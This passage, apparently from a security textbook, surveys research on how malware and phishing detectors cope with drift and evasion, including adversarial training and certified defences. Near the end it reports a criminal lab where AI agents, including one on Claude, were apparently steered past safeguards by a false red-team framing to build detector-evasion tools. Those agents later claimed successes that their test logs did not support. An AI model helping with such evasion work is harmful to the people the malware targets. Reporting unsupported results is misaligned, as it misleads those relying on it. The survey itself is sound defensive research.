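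The detector can also decline to judge unfamiliar apps and put them in quarantine until an analyst has looked at them. Transcend, a method from 2017, measures unfamiliarity with a statistical technique called conformal prediction. Suppose the detector calls a new app malicious. Transcend then compares the app with known malicious ones:

p = known malicious apps at least as unusual as the new one / all known malicious apps

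An app can count as "unusual" if, for example, its score is low for a malicious app. If only 12 of 1,000 known malicious apps are at least as unusual as the new one, p is 0.012. This is below a cut-off of 0.05, so the app is quarantined. *Transcending TRANSCEND* (2020) worked out the theory behind the method and introduced a successor called Transcendent.

The table compares the remedies for Drebin. The 2018 study based its quarantine rule on Transcend, and Kan and colleagues used Transcendent.

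| Remedy | Apps to inspect, 2015–2016 | AUT | Apps to inspect, 2015–2018 | AUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Label 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 1,993 | 0.63 |
| Label 5% | 3,589 | 0.78 | 10,052 | 0.70 |
| Label 25% | 17,989 | 0.82 | 50,355 | 0.76 |
| Label all | 71,988 | 0.82 | 201,490 | 0.79 |
| Quarantine | 10,283 | 0.72 | 29,391 | 0.54 |

Labelling 1% of the apps took about nine working days over two years and recovered more than half of what full retraining did. Quarantine recovered about as much in the first study but took 14 times as much work, and it recovered very little in the second. This comparison is somewhat unfair to quarantine, because analysts who inspect quarantined apps also produce labels, which neither study used for retraining.

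The figures for retraining are probably too favourable, because the detector in the experiments received correct labels every month. Those labels came from VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus products, and its verdicts take about a year to settle, according to research that Pendlebury and colleagues cite. Even with immediate labels, retraining comes too late for the first wave of a new family. In the example above, a detector retrained at the end of October would catch 95% of the new family in November, but it would have missed 48 of October's 60 apps.

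Active learning and quarantine also both depend on the detector being uncertain about the apps it gets wrong. An attacker who disguises his app well enough to get a very low score avoids the analysts as well as the filter, much as the hidden PDFs did when PDFrate's trees agreed on the wrong answer. He could also upload many odd but harmless apps to use up the analysts' 80 inspections a day. Neither study tested its remedies against such an attacker.

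### Attacks on a detector that adapts to drift

Pendlebury and colleagues describe an attack on a classifier as artificially induced, worst-case drift. But an attacker, unlike ordinary drift, responds to the detector, so a detector that copes well with drift may still fail against attackers. Kan and colleagues tested a version of the PDF classifier Hidost in the order of time, and it had an AUT of 0.97 over ten weeks without retraining. Xu and colleagues got all 500 of their malicious files past an earlier version.

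Researchers have also attacked Android detectors, even when they could see only the labels the detectors assigned, but the first study to attack a detector built to adapt to drift used Windows malware. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (April 2026) tested AdvDA, a detector that Li and Bertino had helped to develop.

AdvDA converts a program file into an image and uses three neural networks. The first reduces the image to 512 numbers, and the second uses these to decide whether the program is malicious. The third tries to tell from the same numbers whether the program is old or recent, and the first learns to make this difficult. Training minimises

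error on old programs + λ₁ × error on recent programs + λ₂ × success in telling old from recent

If the third network fails, the second network receives similar inputs for old and recent programs, so it can apply what it learned from the many old examples to recent malware. The method therefore needs few new labels.

Li and colleagues used malware from March to May 2024 as the old data. Each month from July to November, they updated the detector with 500 labelled programs from that month and tested it on the next month's malware. Between 40% and 50% of the families in most of these months hadn't appeared the month before. They then attacked the detector in two ways:

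- **Full knowledge.** The attacker knows the entire model and may change every pixel of the image slightly. This is an attack in feature space, so nobody has to build a program that matches the altered image.
- **Scores only.** The attacker can submit programs and see how confident the detector is that they are malicious. He uses an existing attack called MalGuise, which reroutes the order of steps inside a real program without changing what the program does, and keeps the changes that lower the score.

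They hardened the detector by adversarial training, using one of the two attacks. The table shows the detection rate without an attack, then the share of the detected malware that evaded the detector under each attack. All figures are averages over five months and three false positive rates between 0.5% and 2%.

| Detector | Detection rate, no attack | Full knowledge, small changes | Full knowledge, larger changes | MalGuise |
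|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not hardened | 70.3% | 100% | 100% | 12.9% |
| Hardened against small pixel changes | 66.6% | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% |
| Hardened against MalGuise, recent malware only | 70.0% | 100% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Hardened against MalGuise, old and recent malware | 31.3% | 100% | 100% | 3.2% |

Adapting to drift gave no protection against an attacker with full knowledge. Hardening worked against the attack used in training but not against the other one, and was far less effective when the attacker made larger changes than the defender had prepared for. Training on the larger changes reduced the success rate of such attacks to 12.1%, but lowered the ordinary detection rate to 57.5%. PDFrate's vaccination had also failed when the attack changed.

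MalGuise had a low success rate against the original detector, but on the same malware it got past MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, more than 90% of the time. MalConv makes no adjustment for drift, but it also uses a different type of network from AdvDA, so the comparison doesn't show that adapting to drift helped. Li and colleagues attribute the low rate mainly to AdvDA's image network, which tends to ignore small local changes. They attacked only malware that all nine versions of the detector had caught, which makes the comparison between versions fair but leaves out many borderline programs that would be easier to disguise.

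The 100% figure is also an extreme case, because the altered image may not match any real program. Li and colleagues suggest running several detectors, each hardened against a different attack, and blocking a program if any of them flags it. They haven't tested this, and the detectors' false positives would add up.

### Training on variants that don't exist yet

A defender can try to anticipate new malware instead of waiting for it. *Phantomware* (Rullo, October 2026) does this for Windows malware families of which the defender has only a few examples. Extending the method to Android is future work.

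Rullo first measured the problem with MalConv. For each of 57 families, he trained it on five programs from that family and about 44,500 from the others, then tested it on the family's ten most recent programs. MalConv caught all ten in 34 families and missed at least one in the other 23.

Phantomware doesn't create any actual malware. It works on the 128 numbers to which MalConv reduces each program before making its decision. It picks legitimate programs that lie close to the malware family or at the edge of the legitimate ones, and moves them towards the family:

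new point = g + α × Δ

Here g is the legitimate program's list of numbers, and Δ is the difference between the averages of the family and the chosen legitimate programs, weighted towards the numbers that best separate the two groups. The method draws α at random between 0.1 and 1, so the points lie at various distances from g towards the family. Rullo then retrained only the last layer of MalConv on 50 of these points, labelled as malware, and 2,000 real programs.

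The detection rate on the 570 test programs rose from 89% to 98%, but the false positive rate also rose, from under 1% to between 1% and 8%, depending on the family. A defender can always catch more malware by blocking more programs, and Rullo doesn't compare the two detectors at the same false positive rate, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from anticipating variants. Moving the points towards the right family gave a higher detection rate than moving them towards a randomly chosen one in only 14 of 23 cases. This suggests that part of the benefit comes from treating more of the space near legitimate programs as malicious.

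Rullo also retrained MalConv on files disguised by 11 existing attacks. This worked about as well as using Phantomware, except on five families, but generating the files took about 655 minutes per family, compared with about six for Phantomware.

The retrained detector caught 1,886 of 1,961 malicious files (96%) that Rullo had disguised to get past the original MalConv. As in Lowd and Meek's retraining experiment, the attacker had not adapted to the new detector, and Rullo doesn't report an attack that searched for its weaknesses.

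### Why the malware changed

*Transcending TRANSCEND* attributes the decline in detectors' performance to malware authors who adapt their techniques to evade detection. Kan and colleagues also mention changes in operating systems. The Android data can't show how much each contributed.

Malware writers can't have caused the decline by responding to the Drebin models in these studies, because Pendlebury and colleagues trained theirs after the test apps were written. The writers may have been reacting to commercial antivirus products that look for similar features, using new Android functions like other developers, or moving to a more profitable kind of fraud. A detector in use could decline faster than Drebin did, because attackers would have a reason to study it.

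The scores didn't fall steadily. In the longer study, Drebin's quarterly AUT rose from 0.31 in early 2017 to 0.55 in the third quarter of 2018, then dropped to 0.14 in the last quarter. Nobody had retrained the detector, so these changes must come from the mix of apps in each quarter, which depends on both what criminals write and what the archive collects. In a Windows dataset that Kan and colleagues examined, performance dropped at the start of 2018, when the people who compiled the dataset had deliberately included malware that was harder to detect.

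Both Android studies labeled an app malicious if at least four antivirus products on VirusTotal flagged it, and legitimate if none did. They left out apps flagged by one to three products, about 13% of AndroZoo at the time of the first study. The most successful malicious apps, those that still evade every product, are therefore labeled legitimate, and blocking one counts as a false positive.

To separate adaptation from other drift, researchers would need records of when antivirus vendors changed their models and which features they began to penalise. If malware dropped those features soon afterwards while legitimate apps kept them, that would be good evidence that attackers were responding. AndroZoo records the dates of the apps but not of the vendors' changes.

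## Training malware detectors on their attackers' moves

Defenders can attack their own detector before criminals do, then retrain it on the disguised malware it missed. Retraining PDFrate, a detector of malicious PDFs, against one prepared attack left it vulnerable to the next. Researchers have since replaced the single attack with simulated attackers that look for new disguises after every retraining.

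### The loop of attack and retraining

Adversarial training for malware follows the loop that Li and Vorobeychik used for spam filters. The defender attacks the detector, adds the disguised items to the training data, retrains and repeats. With malware, the defender also discards any variants that the changes have made harmless, since no criminal would send them.

In symbols, the defender looks for the detector f that solves

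minimise over f: the average of [ max loss(f(x′), y) over all x′ in Δ(x) ]

Here y is the correct label of program x, and Δ(x) is the set of variants the attacker could make from it. The maximum inside the brackets represents the attacker's best disguise, and the minimum outside represents retraining the detector. This is a commit-first game like those for spam filters, and the result depends heavily on what Δ(x) contains.

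For image classifiers, researchers usually let Δ(x) contain every picture whose pixel values differ from the original's by no more than a small amount. Every such picture is a valid image and looks the same to a person. The slope of the loss also gives the direction to nudge each pixel.

An attacker can't raise a program's yes-or-no feature by 0.03, and as with PDFs, a change may break the file or alter other features too. A limit on the total change also makes little sense, since nobody compares a malicious program with its original by eye. Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, point out that malware authors face strict limits on the kind of change they can make but hardly any on the amount. They also cite evidence that training on unrealistic changes can make a classifier easier to fool with other changes. They advise training on every change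 a real attacker could make, and on no others.

They tried this on a type of model used in the pipeline of a commercial antivirus product. The model reads a report of what a program did in a sandbox, such as which files it opened and which commands it ran. The simulated attacker could add entries to all 13 categories of the report and replace entries in all but one. It couldn't delete entries, because that would usually mean rewriting the program. If it renamed a file, it had to use the new name throughout the report.

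Tsingenopoulos and colleagues edited the sandbox reports directly, using rules about which changes are safe. This took 45 hours, whereas running every variant in the sandbox for 150 seconds would have taken about seven years. Only the defender can take this shortcut, because he needs to know what a disguised program's features would be but doesn't need to build the program. After several rounds, the attacker's success rate fell from about 100% to about 0%. The malware came from only three families, which the researchers chose because their malicious behavior appears even without an internet connection.

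### Attackers that learn

The simulated attacker in that study used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually learns a policy, a rule for choosing the next action. Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues introduced this kind of attacker against Windows detectors in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They wanted to use it to find a detector's weaknesses automatically and to supply evasive files for adversarial training.

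The first results were modest. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) reports that the 2018 attacker evaded its target 10% to 24% of the time, depending on the dataset, only about 2 percentage points more than random changes did. On one collection, its changes reduced the median number of antivirus products that flagged a file from 54 of 65 to 26, but random changes reduced it to 16. A later attacker, AMG, got 53.84% of files past EMBER, a public Windows detector, but only 2.31% past commercial products on average. These attackers had mostly learned to exploit weaknesses specific to the detector they practised on.

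McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, trained an attack policy that also works against detectors it wasn't trained on. The attacker sees only the label that the target detector gives each app, so the policy is first trained against another detector, which the attacker has trained on separate data. The policy disguises a malicious Android app by adding pieces of code from legitimate apps, which leaves the malware's own code in place. At each step it either adds another piece or submits the app to the detector. It loses 1 point for each added piece and each failed submission, and a success earns as many points as the maximum number of steps. The policy therefore learns to evade the detector with few changes and few queries.

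The 42 targets covered every combination of seven detector types, three feature sets and two training datasets from different years. The practice detectors covered the same 42 combinations, giving 1,764 pairings. The table shows the share of malicious apps that evaded the target within 20 queries, with the average number of queries per app in brackets. In the first column, the practice detector differed from the target only in its training data.

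| Attack | Matching practice detector | All pairings |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 96.6% (3.6) | 78.8% (7.4) |
| APG | 77.7% (6.5) | 65.2% (9.3) |
| AdvDroidZero | 61.5% (10.6) | 61.5% (10.6) |
| EvadeDroid | 69.7% (9.9) | 56.6% (11.7) |
| Random choices | 62.6% (10.0) | 59.4% (10.4) |

The average of 7.4 queries includes failed attempts. Dividing it by the success rate gives about 9.4 queries for each app that got through.

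All five attackers could add the same pieces of code, so the last row shows how much of the success came from the code itself. Random choices worked 59.4% of the time, and the learned policy added about 19 percentage points. The comparison disadvantages the three earlier attacks because they rely on confidence scores, which they could get here only from the practice detector.

Apps disguised using the practice detector and sent to the target unchanged evaded it only 43.3% of the time. The policy exceeded this rate within three queries on average, because it could keep changing an app after a failure. A strict limit on queries would therefore remove much of the policy's advantage, but the prepared apps would still get through.

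These percentages cover only apps that all the detectors caught before any disguise. The attacks also succeeded more often as the detector aged, rising from 70.0% on malware from the year of its training data to 95.4% on malware from three years later. Drift and deliberate evasion therefore reinforce each other. McFadden and colleagues calculated how each piece of code would change an app's features instead of building and running every disguised app, so the results also depend on the additions never breaking an app.

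### What the training gained

To harden the detectors, McFadden and colleagues gave the simulated attacker full access to them, including their scores. In each of 15 rounds, they trained a new attacker from scratch and added every successful disguise it found during training to the detectors' training data. For comparison, they hardened the same detectors with APG, which always adds the piece of code that lowers the score most. The table shows averages over the seven types of detector.

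| Hardened with | Evasion by REPLICANT | Evasion by APG | F1, first month | F1 over three years (AUT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% | 0.773 | 0.278 |
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% | 0.748 | 0.295 |

On average, training on REPLICANT's disguises protected the detectors better against APG than training on APG's own did. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to variety, since APG keeps returning to a small set of changes, while a policy that is still learning tries many. But APG still got 51.2% of malware past one detector, the neural network HCC, even after HCC had trained on REPLICANT's disguises.

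Hardening with REPLICANT reduced the average F1 score in the first month by 0.056, from 0.804. The drop ranged from zero for one neural network to 0.179 for a linear detector. These figures don't show how much the false positive rate rose. Over three years, the hardened detectors did slightly better than the originals, whose AUT was 0.267, but both scored poorly.

Another 2026 study, *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues), reported almost complete protection for Windows detectors. It used an attacker called MAB-malware, which learns which changes tend to succeed and then removes the unnecessary ones. In each round, the attacker looked for disguises that would fool the latest version of the defender's random forest. As in Li and Vorobeychik's spam experiments, the defender kept the disguises from all earlier rounds in the training data.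 The table shows the share of malware that evaded the detector.

| Malware family | No hardening | One round | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% |

A single round of adversarial training was almost useless against DCRat, and a defender who stopped there would have concluded that the method doesn't work. The attacker found 155 new disguises in each of three rounds before the detector had seen enough of them to stop the rest.

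Over the repeated rounds, accuracy on ordinary files rose from 90% to 98% for Strab and from 98% to 100% for DCRat, and it stayed at 100% for Mokes. At least 98% of the files that the final detectors flagged were malicious. But each detector only had to separate one malware family from legitimate programs, which is much easier than an antivirus product's task, so these results are weak evidence about false positives in real use.

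The samples were also small. Jurečková and colleagues used 250 malicious files per family for training and testing together, and the percentages fit test sets of 48, 53 and 50 malicious files. If those sizes are right, the 1.89% for Strab is one file, and the study's claim that evasion came to require a hundred times as many queries, up from 31 to 3,118, rests on that file alone. Zero evasions in 50 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

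The experiment used only one attacker, MAB-malware, for both training and testing. A success rate of 0% therefore means that none of MAB-malware's moves still worked. The experiment doesn't show how the detectors would do against an attacker with different moves.

### Moves the defender left out

McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors with only half of the available pieces of code. REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time when it was limited to the same half, and 91.3% of the time when it could use all the pieces. It succeeded 96.1% of the time against detectors trained on APG's disguises. Adversarial training had taught the detectors to recognise particular additions, and most of the protection disappeared when the attacker used others.

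A defender has to keep hardening the detector as malware and attackers change. In a three-year test, updating unhardened detectors with 400 labelled apps a month raised their AUT from 0.267 to 0.498 but left evasion at 98.2%. The same updates raised evasion of hardened detectors from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding a new round of adversarial training each month kept evasion at 0.6% and the AUT at 0.490.

However, the attacker in this test was fixed and never practised on the updated detectors. The fixed attacker got only 0.1% of malware past the hardened detectors, while an attacker with full access to them got 9.9% past, though the two tests covered different periods. The 0.6% is therefore probably too low for an attacker who also updates his methods every month.

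New moves aren't hard for attackers to find. Windows programs contain a list of the system functions they import, and many detectors use this list as evidence. In *Learning to Look Benign*, Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026) added imports typical of legitimate software to malware without removing any existing ones. Their attacker knew which features the detector used and had similar training data, but didn't know the model's weights. A neural network chose imports to make each malware program look like the type of legitimate software it already resembled most, such as office or security tools.

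The detector caught 87.5% of malware before the attack. This fell to 30% when the attack added 20 imports and to 5% when it added 50. As with good words, the choice of imports mattered much more than the number. Twenty random imports had almost no effect, and adding the 20 most common in the chosen type of software only reduced detection to 69%.

Dautartas and colleagues modified ten real malicious files and submitted them to VirusTotal. The average number of products that flagged a file fell from 48.7 to 22.3 after they added 50 imports. This suggests that the imports helped the files evade detection, but adding them also meant adding new sections to the file, and a comparison with the untouched originals can't separate the two effects. The researchers propose using such files for adversarial training but haven't tried it.

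Defenders could also train on a shared collection of disguised malware. Košťál and Jureček built one with 77,943 modified Windows files, using five attack programs. Of the files that EMBER had detected before modification, 98.4% got past it in one part of the collection and 92.2% in the other. Most leading antivirus products and a 2024 version of EMBER resisted the modified files much better. A detector trained on this collection might therefore learn mainly about the older EMBER's weaknesses.

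Some of the files may also be broken, because Košťál and Jureček didn't check whether they still worked after being modified. Training on broken files can waste the detector's capacity on changes that no attacker could use. The researchers did replace or remove the files from almost 3,000 cases in which one attack program had returned its input unchanged or produced the same file from different inputs.

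Training on disguised malware strengthens a detector only when the files are labelled correctly. When Košťál and Jureček added disguised malware labelled as legitimate, amounting to only 0.5% of the training data, evasion of the retrained detector rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. A vendor who collects disguised malware from customers therefore has to be sure of its labels, but the best-disguised files are the most likely to be mislabelled.

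### Limiting the weight of each feature

A designer can make all of the attacker's moves less effective instead of guessing them. Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter was easy to defeat because a few words had very large weights. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), Demontis, Melis and colleagues trained Sec-SVM, a version of the Android detector Drebin that spreads its weights more evenly.

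The method puts a limit c on the size of every weight. Changing one yes-or-no feature can then lower the score by at most c, so an attacker who has to close a gap needs

number of changes ≥ gap / c

For example, if a malicious app scores 3 points above the threshold and two features have weights of −1.5, adding those two features is enough to evade detection. If weights are limited to 0.2 in size, the attacker has to change at least 15 features. In practice, the app's score may also be closer to the threshold, because the limit applies to the weights of features that indicate malware too. Demontis and colleagues found that evading Sec-SVM took about ten times as many changes as evading the original classifier.

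Having to make ten times as many changes may not much hinder an attacker who can add code freely. When McFadden and colleagues attacked Sec-SVM with a matching practice detector, REPLICANT evaded it 98.2% of the time, compared with 99.1% for the ordinary linear detector. Sec-SVM's more even weights did help against a less skilled attacker, as random choices succeeded 54.3% of the time, compared with 74.2% against the ordinary detector. But the even weights also lowered F1 in the first month from 0.817 to 0.787.

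Spreading weights evenly helped more when combined with adversarial training. After both linear detectors had trained on APG's disguises, REPLICANT still evaded the ordinary one 99.9% of the time but Sec-SVM only 48.4%. However, this training reduced Sec-SVM's F1 to 0.683. Training it on REPLICANT's disguises cut evasion to 8.9% but reduced F1 to 0.608. A designer could also limit only the weights of features that are easy to change, and let the detector rely more on conserved features.

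### Certified guarantees

Limiting each weight to at most c gives a small mathematical guarantee that an attacker needs at least gap / c changes to evade the filter, where gap is how far the item's score is above the detection threshold. This holds even for attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which adversarial training can't guarantee, but the calculation only works for linear filters. Randomised smoothing gives a similar guarantee for any classifier by running it on many random, incomplete versions of an item and taking a vote.

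One version hides most of the features in each round of voting. Suppose there are n features, the classifier sees k of them at a time, and the attacker changes r. The chance that a random selection contains none of the changed features is

P(no changed feature) = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Whenever the selection misses all the changes, the classifier sees exactly what it would have seen before the attack and gives the same verdict. The attacker can therefore only affect the remaining votes.

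For the import attack, realistic numbers come from the dataset of Dautartas and colleagues, which has 2,713 features, one per function. If each vote uses 27 randomly selected features and the attacker adds 20 imports, about 82% of selections contain none of them, so the share of votes for "malicious" can fall by at most 18 percentage points. If that share was above 68% before the attack, most votes will still be for "malicious" whichever 20 imports the attacker adds, even if the attacker knows the whole model. In practice the defender estimates the share from a few thousand random selections, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

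The drawback is that each vote is based on very little evidence. A malicious program in this dataset imports 111 of the 2,713 functions on average, so a selection of 27 features includes only about one function that the program imports. With so little evidence, a classifier will tend to miss more malware or block more legitimate programs. Giving it more features makes it more accurate but weakens the guarantee. With more than about 90 features per vote, the attacker's 20 imports could affect half of the votes, and no program would be certified against them.

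The attacker can still add more imports than the guarantee covers. To cover 50 added imports, the same classifier could certify only programs with about 90% of the votes, and a malware author may be able to add hundreds. A single change to a program can also alter several features at once, so a guarantee for 20 features may cover far fewer real changes. The guarantee also doesn't help with malware that the classifier misses before any attack, such as a new family, and it doesn't limit false positives.

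Tsingenopoulos and colleagues offer a guarantee that restricts the kinds of change an attacker may make to a program but not the amount. They call a detector p-robust if the best possible attack policy fails to get a share p of malicious programs past it. They prove that this holds exactly when the policy's expected reward is 1 − p. Since the attacker earns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, this nearly restates the definition. To use the result, the defender needs the best possible policy, but reinforcement learning only finds the best one it can within the training time. Even if the trained attacker never succeeds, a better one might. The guarantee also doesn't cover kinds of change that the defender didn't include.

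## How attackers in the field get past detectors

Researchers, or programs they wrote, carried out most of the attacks on malware detectors described so far. Criminals have different skills and costs, so a defender who prepares only for researchers' methods may be spending money to stop the wrong attacker. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that research on attacks and defences has moved away from what criminals do.

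Attackers can compute gradients to find which small changes lower a classifier's score fastest, as Šrndić and Laskov did with their stand-in for PDFrate. Apruzzese and colleagues, who include staff from Meta and the antivirus maker Norton, looked for signs that criminals also use gradients.

### What real phishing pages looked like

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI failures, held over 1,600 reports in August 2022. A search for "evasion" found two reports, and one for "adversarial machine learning" found six. These low counts are weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because criminals don't report their successes and victims seldom know why a filter failed.

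A security company then gave the researchers records from its phishing detector, which compares screenshots of web pages with the sites of well-known brands. In July 2022 the detector produced uncertain results for 9,174 pages and passed them to human analysts. The researchers inspected about 4,600 of these before finding 100, or about 2%, that someone might have altered to fool the detector. The others looked different from anything in the training data, for example because a brand had a new logo.

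The phishers used simple tricks on those 100 pages. They restyled the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left the name out on 16. Phishers have used tricks like these against text-recognition software for decades, and none requires knowledge of the model.

The title "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" claims more than this evidence can prove, as Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge in their conference slides. Researchers can't tell from a finished phishing page how the attacker made it. They also examined only pages that the detector couldn't classify with confidence. An attacker who could compute gradients would probably keep changing a page until the detector classified it as harmless with high confidence, and analysts would then never see it. The study shows that simple tricks are common among borderline pages, but it can't rule out better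 attacks among the pages that passed easily.

A phishing page also has to fool the person who opens it. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) showed 126 people screenshots of real phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector, without telling them that the study was about phishing. The company behind the detector had supplied hundreds of these pages, most of them poorly made. Some pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, but most participants found others suspicious. A phisher who blurs a logo to get past the detector may therefore lose victims, much as a spammer does when he pads his advertisement with too many words. Draganovic and colleagues advise companies to deal first with the pages that fool both the detector and its users.

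### Attacking a system instead of a model

Researchers usually attack a single classifier that responds immediately, but Facebook's defence against spam, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe from the inside, has four layers. The first checks whether a script is posting, the second whether the sender obtained the account legitimately, and the third whether the account behaves like a spammer's. Only the fourth examines the post's content, and most research attacks target that layer.

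A spammer whom Facebook blocks usually can't tell which layer caught him. Facebook may ban him, remove the post, ask him to prove that he is human, or wait before acting, and it may respond differently to the same post the next time. Lowd and Meek's search for good words needed thousands of prompt, consistent verdicts, and the first layer exists partly to stop such repeated testing. This description comes from Facebook and includes no figures on how much spam still gets through, so it is unclear how much harder these defenses make the attacker's task.

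Query counts alone can be a misleading measure of the work an attack takes, as a public contest in 2021 showed. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that each got past seven detectors but still looked the same. Four teams succeeded with every page, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The two-person winning team took 42 days to get down to 320 queries, while the person who came third, with 608, finished in 12 days. The winning attack therefore took up to seven times as many person-days, though the winners spent some of that time waiting to see how the others did. The team with 9,982 queries seems to have automated its search, which probably saved it a lot of human effort.

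Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that researchers defining a threat model should state what the attacker knows and can do at every stage of the system, and estimate what the attack and the defence would cost, including people's time. They reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only 5% tested malware, phishing or intrusion detectors, and 27% didn't mention costs. According to their slides, three papers gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

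A defender can then compare the cost of a defence with the loss it would prevent. Suppose an elaborate attack would cost a mail provider $500,000 and has a 1% chance of happening in a given year. The expected loss is $5,000 a year, so a defence that costs $50,000 a year isn't worth buying even if it works perfectly. This calculation is weak because nobody can estimate the 1% well for an attack that leaves no trace of how the attacker found it.

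Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) had already made this criticism in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complaining that papers on defences mostly studied toy games unrelated to any specific security concern. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still reports no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to get past a network intrusion detector. It takes this claim from earlier work by Apruzzese and others, so it isn't a separate finding.

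However, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker without gradients can try random changes and keep the best. Xu and colleagues defeated two PDF classifiers this way, and Skylight got past Cylance with a lucky guess about a game. The absence of gradients in the field is a reason not to spend heavily on defences against gradient-based attacks alone, but it doesn't justify ignoring attackers who search by trial and error.

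How many attackers search for a disguise that gets past a detector depends on how much effort the search takes. In 2022, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, explained why such attacks were not his first concern. Apruzzese and colleagues quote him as saying that the hard part was engineering a tool that could produce many different attacks with no obvious mark in common, not computing the disguise. Four years later, Sophos found a criminal group using AI to build such a tool.

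### A criminal testing laboratory

Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*, published in June 2026, describes a laboratory for testing malware against the products of Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. These products scan files and also monitor what programs do on a computer. Sophos discovered the laboratory because its own product was running there. An unfamiliar machine, registered under a customer's account, raised alerts about malicious files in a test folder.

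The attacker had set up one virtual machine with Sophos' product, one with CrowdStrike's and one with neither, as a control. The control would show whether a program worked at all. If the program ran there but failed on another machine, the security product was the likely cause. Xu and colleagues used a sandbox for the same purpose when they attacked PDF classifiers.

Several AI agents shared the work. One, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, set rules for the others. Another tested programs against the security products, and the rest did supporting jobs such as writing documentation and setting up machines. The agents were told to pick techniques from published security research, try them in the laboratory and report the results. The attacker tested more than 70 techniques in nearly 80 modules this way.

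People still ran the process, reviewing the results and deciding how to proceed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Uses AI to Build EDR Evasion Tools*, the malware itself contained no AI. A separate tool for exploring a victim's network was less autonomous than it looked, because it chose each step from a fixed list. Sophos suspects that the attacker described the project as a red-team exercise (an authorised test of defences) to get round Claude's safeguards.

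The evidence on whether the modules worked is poor. The agents reported many failures at first, but later reported that almost every module got past the products. Sophos found that the recorded test output didn't necessarily support the later reports. Rafe Pilling, Sophos's director of threat intelligence, told Help Net Security (*Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion*) that the company couldn't fully explain the mismatch, but that hallucinations, false statements made up by a language model, had probably contributed. If he is right, the attacker's test results were too optimistic, the same problem faced by a developer who trusts held-out accuracy.

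Sophos connects the laboratory with a group that has deployed ransomware and stolen data. It doesn't report that any program from the laboratory got past a product on a victim's machine, and it gives no success rate for any of the three products, so it's unclear whether the group's malware became harder to detect. Sophos also has an interest in how its own product appears. The case does show that an active criminal group thought systematic testing was worth the effort, and that AI agents could do much of the routine work.

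### Counting malware linked to AI

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) offers evidence of how common such methods are, which one laboratory can't show. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, searched records from customers' computers for 405 malware samples it had collected with some link to AI, and found only 12, or 3%. The others were mainly researchers' demonstrations, files that companies used to test their own defences, and ordinary malware that borrowed the name of an AI product.

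Eight of the 12 files were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that its author probably wrote partly with a language model. (The text mentions seven, but the file list contains eight, which matches the total of 12.) Palo Alto's software raised an alert for all 12, and Unit 42 concludes that AI affects how criminals write malware but doesn't help it evade detection.

The count helps correct alarming claims based on public malware collections, but it could miss a great deal. Unit 42 searched for exact copies by hash, so it would rarely find an attacker who builds a new file for each victim. The Sophos laboratory had a program for producing such files.

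The records from customers' computers also covered only December 2024 to June 2025, more than a year before Unit 42 published the count. Malware that first appeared later could not have matched them.

A larger problem is that a sample can enter the collection only after somebody notices its link to AI. In Help Net Security's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, Lindsay Kaye of HUMAN Security says that tidy comments can reveal that a model wrote a script. Compiling a program into machine code removes those comments. The best-hidden malware, whether a person or a model wrote it, may not be in any collection because nobody has detected it. Palo Alto's products caught all 12 samples, but this is less impressive than it sounds because researchers already knew about every file.

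The number of files is also a poor measure of harm. One of the 12, a fake recipe program, reached more than 50 organisations, so the 3% could represent many more attempted infections than the remaining 97%. But the collection included malware whose only connection with AI was its branding, so 12 is an overestimate of how many attackers used AI.

Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* counts customers' security incidents instead of files. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the company tagged 86 incidents as involving AI. Analysts reviewed them, found that 34 were real attacks involving AI, and added four more that they knew from other investigations. In 35 of these 38 cases, the attackers were exploiting AI products or their names, most often by offering a fake installer. The attackers used AI, or possibly used it, to make their tools in only three cases, which are the most relevant here. The tags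 missed all three, which were among the four that analysts added.

When Arctic Wolf, another security company, collected its AI-assisted samples, 39% had no detections from antivirus products that rely on signatures. Signatures are patterns taken from known malware, so a new file doesn't have one yet. This is compatible with Unit 42's finding because Unit 42 credits its detections to methods such as watching a program's behaviour and running it in a sandbox. Arctic Wolf could link only 1.4% of its samples to known attacks or attackers, which agrees with Unit 42's view that most such malware hasn't been used much.

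### Filters that are language models

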